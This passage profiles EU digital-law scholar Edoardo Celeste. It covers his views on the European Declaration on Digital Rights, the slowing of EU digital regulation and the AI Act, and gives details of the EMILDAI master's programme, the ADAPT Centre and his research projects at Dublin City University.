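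- **Sustainable development and use of digital technology.** Technology should do as little environmental and social harm as possible, and people should use it to help the environment.
- **Sustainable digital products and services.** This is the principle in Article 23, which covers a product from its design to its disposal.
- **Disclosure of environmental impact.** Under Article 24, users should have the information they need to make responsible choices.

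The 2025 chapter had counted a single principle, with Article 23 as its substance and Article 24 as its procedure. The extra, more general principle has the weakest textual basis of the three because it comes from the chapter's political commitments ("we commit to..."), which Celeste had earlier classed as political statements rather than rights or principles.

*Operationalising the Twin Transition* (2026), an article with a DCU affiliation, offers some evidence on whether such principles change policy. It compares the AI strategies of all 27 member states and finds that they often differ starkly in the priority they give to the environment, which it attributes to different attitudes to the economics of innovation. It concludes that soft law alone cannot fully solve the problem. This gives reason to doubt that the Declaration will achieve much, as does the modest record of earlier Internet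 bills of rights.

### Is the EU putting on the brakes?

By late 2025, binding EU law was also under pressure. Celeste described the change in *A 'Braking' of EU Digital Constitutionalism?*, a blog post for DCU Law and Tech that the news site PYMNTS summarised on 21 November. According to that summary, he argues that the EU spent a decade building fundamental rights into its digital laws, which came to work as constitutional tools even though they rank below the EU treaties. Besides the GDPR, these laws include the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest of them. He argues that this process is now slowing down, for one reason inside the EU and one outside it.

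The internal reason is worry about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, criticised the complexity of EU digital law in a 2024 report and treated detailed regulation as an obstacle to innovation. Scholars had already used the term "actification" for the EU's habit of passing one "act" after another, and Celeste writes of a fear that it has become "hectic-fication".

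The external reason is the second Trump administration. In August 2025, for example, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Celeste speaks of a "weaponisation" of EU digital law, in which laws such as the Digital Services Act become bargaining chips in wider political negotiations.

In response, he recommends that the EU treat "simplification" as making its digital laws clearer and more coherent while keeping the safeguards. He also recommends that it strengthen its digital sovereignty to protect fundamental rights, without becoming protectionist. The tariff threats make this second proposal more sensible than it was in his earlier work, because a Europe that depends on American suppliers is easier to pressure and may give up rules that protect people's rights. Greater independence can therefore protect those rights indirectly,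 even if a European cloud service treats its users no better than an American one. But this reasoning could justify almost any subsidy to European industry, which makes his distinction between sovereignty and sovereignism harder to draw.

Other scholars disagree about how much needs to change. Raffiotta, in *"Shaping Europe's Digital Future" Through a Change of Perspective*, argues that overlapping rules and authorities create legal uncertainty and may discourage investment. *Standing up for the European Digital Constitution*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, defends the digital rulebook as a "vital asset" for liberal democracy. Celeste is nearer to the second position, but by calling for clearer law he accepts part of Raffiotta's complaint. Marcelin (2025), writing for the European Parliament's research service in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, gives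 Celeste some support by cautioning that simplification may not be enough to boost innovation. If so, the EU could weaken its safeguards for little gain.

The AI Act, which remains in force, has since become a test of the distinction. The 2026 delay to its high-risk rules does not make them clearer, and it means that job applicants, for example, will wait longer for protection under the Act. The amendments also widen the legal basis for detecting bias, which is closer to what Celeste means by simplification. He wrote his post before the amendments, so it does not show how he would judge them.

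In October 2026, Celeste gave a talk in Brazil titled "The Geopolitical Challenges of Digital Constitutionalism". The Digital Constitutionalism Network reports that on 21 October he took part in a conversation about constitutionalism and sovereignty at FGV Direito SP, a law school in São Paulo. The network also announced an in-person lecture by him on the same date at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Belo Horizonte, about an hour away by air. He may have done both in a day, or one of the dates may be wrong. The notices don't describe his arguments.

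### What he has said about the AI Act

Celeste has said much less about the AI Act than about data protection. None of the 40 titles in his curriculum vitae's publication list, which runs to 2023, mentions the Act, and he wrote his chapter on the European Declaration while it was still a proposal.

That chapter contains his clearest comments on the content of the AI Act. Celeste connects the Declaration's articles on AI with two ideas in the proposal, that AI should serve people and that people should know when they are dealing with it. He noted that the proposed articles did not state the first idea, though the Commission's explanatory memorandum did and the requirement of human oversight implied it. Article 1 of the final law does state it, listing the promotion of "human centric and trustworthy" AI as one of the Act's purposes.

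This and his criticism of AI's environmental impact show what he wants the law to achieve. They reveal little about how he would settle harder questions of detail, such as which systems should count as high-risk or what developers of the most capable models should have to prove before release. He has begun working on such details with computer scientists. In June 2026 the Digital Constitutionalism Network (2026) announced an article by him and four colleagues that compares the impact assessments required under the GDPR and the AI Act.

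## What does he run at Dublin City University, and how does he work with AI researchers?

Celeste teaches and writes with computer scientists. Since October 2021 he has chaired the European Master in Law, Data and Artificial Intelligence (EMILDAI), a two-year degree that DCU coordinates. Its original partners were the universities of Avignon in France, León in Spain and Pisa in Italy. EMILDAI belongs to Erasmus Mundus, an EU scheme that funds joint master's courses and scholarships for students from around the world.

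### A degree for lawyers and programmers

DCU had already taught law and computing together in a one-year master's in data protection and privacy, which it launched in 2020. The law and computing schools run the degree jointly and take turns to chair it. Irina Tal, an assistant professor in the School of Computing, told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that the programmes grew out of a need for people who understand both data protection law and computing.

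A hospital that wants to train an AI system on patient records, for instance, has to know whether the GDPR applies to those records. The regulation does not cover truly anonymous data, but deleting the names may not be enough, because someone might recognise a patient from a rare illness and a postcode. The hospital needs a lawyer to explain the legal test and a programmer to try to re-identify the patients, preferably two people who understand each other.

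The EU awarded EMILDAI a first grant of more than €5 million. ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT to work alongside DCU as a Research Associate Partner* (2022) reported the launch on 25 March, but DCU had probably announced it at least a month earlier, because Irish Tech News' *DCU launches new EU-funded Masters in Law, Data and Artificial Intelligence* encouraged students to apply when admissions opened on 28 February. At the time, DCU was the only Irish institution coordinating an Erasmus Mundus joint master's.

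At the launch, Celeste justified the degree by pointing to the EU's investment in its "digital decade", the years to 2030, and said it would "educate future leaders in this sector". He told the IAPP that DCU's programmes combine law with "a hands-on investigation of digital technologies" and teach both the risks and the potential of AI. He also said that the EU leads in regulating digital technology, which helps explain why so many of the modules deal with EU law.

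### What the students study

The programme is worth 120 ECTS credits, equivalent to two years of full-time study. Students join either a law stream or a computing stream. According to Dublin City University's *European Master in Law, Data and Artificial Intelligence*, the law stream requires an upper second-class honours degree with substantial law content, and the computing stream requires a lower second-class honours degree in a computing subject. Applicants with a different degree can qualify with significant professional experience in the field.

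Both streams spend the first year in Dublin on an introduction to law, data and AI. They separate in the second year, which under the original plan looked like this:

| Stream and specialisation | Third semester | Fourth semester |
|---|---|---|
| Law, data governance | Avignon, in French | Pisa, AI law and ethics, in English |
| Law, cybersecurity | León, in Spanish | Pisa, AI law and ethics, in English |
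| Computing, data governance | Avignon, in French | Avignon, in French |
| Computing, cybersecurity | León, in Spanish | León, in Spanish |

Each graduate receives a joint degree from the universities on their route. The computing students do not go to Pisa for the semester on AI law and ethics, even though they are the most likely to build AI systems. They have to get most of their grounding in the subject during the shared first year.

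Every student needed English and either French or Spanish, and for Avignon, non-native speakers had to show French at C1, the second-highest level on the European scale. These requirements shut out many good applicants, particularly programmers who have worked only in English. DCU still receives "hundreds" of applications a year, according to Tal, and the students who arrived in 2023 came from four continents.

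More than 70 public and private organisations help with work placements, seminars and summer schools. Graduates can become, for example, data protection officers, whom the GDPR requires some organisations to appoint. The first cohort graduated on 28 March 2025 (ADAPT Centre, *A Historic Milestone for EMILDAI*, 2025).

### New partners and a second grant

EMILDAI (2025) announced that Erasmus University Rotterdam and Brazil's Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) would also join from the 2026–2028 intake. Celeste met staff of FGV Rio Law in Rio de Janeiro to conclude the agreement. Students can now spend six months there specialising in global digital regulation, taught entirely in English. The other new specialisation, presumably taught in Rotterdam, is fundamental rights and sustainability, which is close to Celeste's recent research.

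The expansion also relaxes the language rule. *Law, Data and Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the British course directory Prospects, lists French as a requirement only for the Avignon track and Spanish only for the León track. Other students need only English.

The Brazilian partner also matters because of Celeste's concern about "normative colonialism". An EU-funded degree that teaches EU law to students from other continents is one way the EU's digital rules spread. A semester in Rio lets some students examine those rules from outside the EU.

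In November 2026 the European Commission awarded the programme a further €3.6 million. According to Info León's *Europa concede 3,6M€ al máster internacional en Derecho, Datos e Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the money will pay for research, scholarships and travel between the universities. The funding secures the programme until 2032, with room for about a hundred students. Diario de León's *La UE concede 3,6 millones de euros a la Universidad de León* (2026) adds that there will be more scholarships.

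Even so, all hundred students are unlikely to get a full scholarship. A full scholarship has so far covered tuition and paid a stipend of €1,400 a month, or €33,600 over two years. A hundred stipends at that rate would cost €3.36 million and leave very little for anything else.

The number of universities that will take part is also uncertain. Info León mentions five, including León, whereas FGV counts six. One partner may have left, or the newspaper may have miscounted.

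### The ADAPT Centre

The ADAPT Centre, which supports EMILDAI, is an AI research centre with researchers at eight universities, including DCU. Its *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025* (2025), a call for applicants, lists large language models, speech, health informatics, disinformation, privacy and data governance among the centre's fields. Research Ireland, the state agency that replaced Science Foundation Ireland and the Irish Research Council in 2024, funds the centre. The Irish Research Council had funded Celeste's doctorate.

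Celeste's connection to ADAPT is looser than his title on the centre's website might suggest. The Royal Irish Academy lists him as an "investigator" at ADAPT, ADAPT called him a "member" in 2022, and DCU says only that he is "affiliated" with it. ADAPT lists his profile under artificial intelligence and under privacy and ethics. None of these descriptions includes a role in managing the centre, and his academic post is at DCU.

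ADAPT is also an associate partner of EMILDAI, as are a law research centre in France and an information science institute in Italy. These three support the programme, while the universities teach it and award the degree.

Celeste has written joint papers, which are better evidence of collaboration than a listing on a website. During the pandemic he worked with Tal, Malika Bendechache and others on a pilot survey of Irish attitudes to privacy. These attitudes mattered because Ireland's contact-tracing app was voluntary, so it could help only if enough people trusted it and installed it. A pilot survey tries out questions on a limited group before a larger study, so it cannot by itself establish what the whole country thinks. Tal is also the colleague who described DCU's joint teaching to the IAPP, so at least one of Celeste's research partnerships overlaps with his work on the master's programmes.

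In 2022 he published a paper with Sheila Castilho, Andy Way and others on legal texts for machine translation. Translation systems learn from texts that people have already translated, and small errors matter more in law than in most other writing. Celeste's reading of the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, for example, depends on the difference between "everyone has the right to" and "everyone should". A system that blurred the two could turn a principle into a right in a sentence that still read well, and a lawyer is more likely than a programmer to notice the mistake.

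The two papers have little in common except that each needed some legal knowledge, which suggests that he joins other people's projects as a lawyer when they touch on his field. The 2026 article on impact assessments under the GDPR and the AI Act is much closer to his main work.

### The research cluster and the law institute

Celeste has coordinated the Law and Tech Research Cluster at DCU since September 2020. Tal describes it as where the law and computing schools do research together. The cluster has close ties with the Digital Constitutionalism Network, which Celeste helped to found. Applicants for the network's visiting fellowship must explain how their project would contribute to the cluster's research.

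On 22 January 2026 the cluster announced a two-day academic event, "The Gavel and the Algorithm: Courts' Role in a Data-Driven World". Courts decide disputes about algorithms, such as whether a platform was entitled to remove a post, and they may also use AI themselves. Under the AI Act, systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law count as high-risk. The event's subject fits with Celeste's writing on the "constitutionalising role" of national courts.

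The cluster also includes doctoral students from other parts of the university. ADAPT Centre's *PhD position in children's online safety and protection of LGBTQ groups* advertised a place at DCU's Anti-Bullying Centre, starting in September 2024, with Celeste as one of three supervisors. The student would belong to the cluster and to EPILDAI, a European doctoral network in law, data and AI. DCU has also advertised a PhD on military AI and the EU's foreign, defence and digital policies, with Celeste and Ken McDonagh as supervisors. According to Dublin City University's *Dr Edoardo Celeste*, he has reached the maximum number of PhD students he can supervise.

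He is also deputy director of the Dublin European Law Institute at DCU. His ADAPT Centre profile, which is older, lists him instead as deputy director of the DCU Law Research Centre. Neither profile lists both posts. The institute may have replaced the centre, or he may have moved from one to the other, so the profiles don't show that he holds both posts now.

### Disinformation, and law as code

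DCU names Celeste as an investigator on two larger research projects. The first, HARD DISC, deals with online disinformation, which is false information spread to deceive. Its full title, "Human centered approach and regulatory dimension in developing an interoperable and secure cyberspace", suggests an interest in cybersecurity too. Disinformation is awkward for lawyers because much of it is legal. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore does not ban it outright, but requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The project returns Celeste to the subject of *The Content Governance Dilemma*.

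The second project, HARNESS, is an EU-funded network that trains 13 doctoral students in ethics, law and technology. The Universidad Politécnica de Madrid coordinates it, and eight other institutions take part, including DCU and Trinity College Dublin. Another partner, Mykolas Romeris University in Vilnius, says in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data-Intensive Technologies* that the EU's new rules on data and AI need to come with reliable tools that let citizens and civil society quickly understand and respond to new threats to fundamental rights.

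HARNESS studies how new AI systems and the EU laws that regulate them will affect people, before the effects are fully visible. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists three cases that the network will examine in detail: foundation models (general-purpose AI models), the effect of regulation on competitiveness, and user-controlled digital identities in the EU's planned data-sharing systems.

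One of its methods is "law as code", which means writing legal rules in a form that a computer can process. For example, a programmer could write the AI Act's rule on software that sorts job applications as a condition. A company would then enter what its software does, and the program would list the duties that follow. That could save a small firm a lot in legal fees. The method works less well where the law uses a word like "appropriate", as in the GDPR's requirement for appropriate security measures. A program can list the requirement, but a person still has to judge whether the measures are good enough.

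Celeste probably has a modest part in HARNESS. *Ethics of AI Foundational Models*, Dublin City University's advertisement for one of the 13 doctoral places, does not mention him. It names the university's Institute of Ethics, which belongs to a different school from his, as the DCU group in the network. The institute's director, Bert Gordijn, supervises the project with Elena Montiel of the Madrid university, where the student will spend six months part-time analysing real language models.

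Claudia Silva Battagin, the student whose topic is closest to his, works across the city at Trinity. She studies how the EU's rules for AI balance innovation with fundamental rights (ADAPT Centre, *Claudia Silva Battagin*). Maria Grazia Porcedda and David Lewis supervise her.
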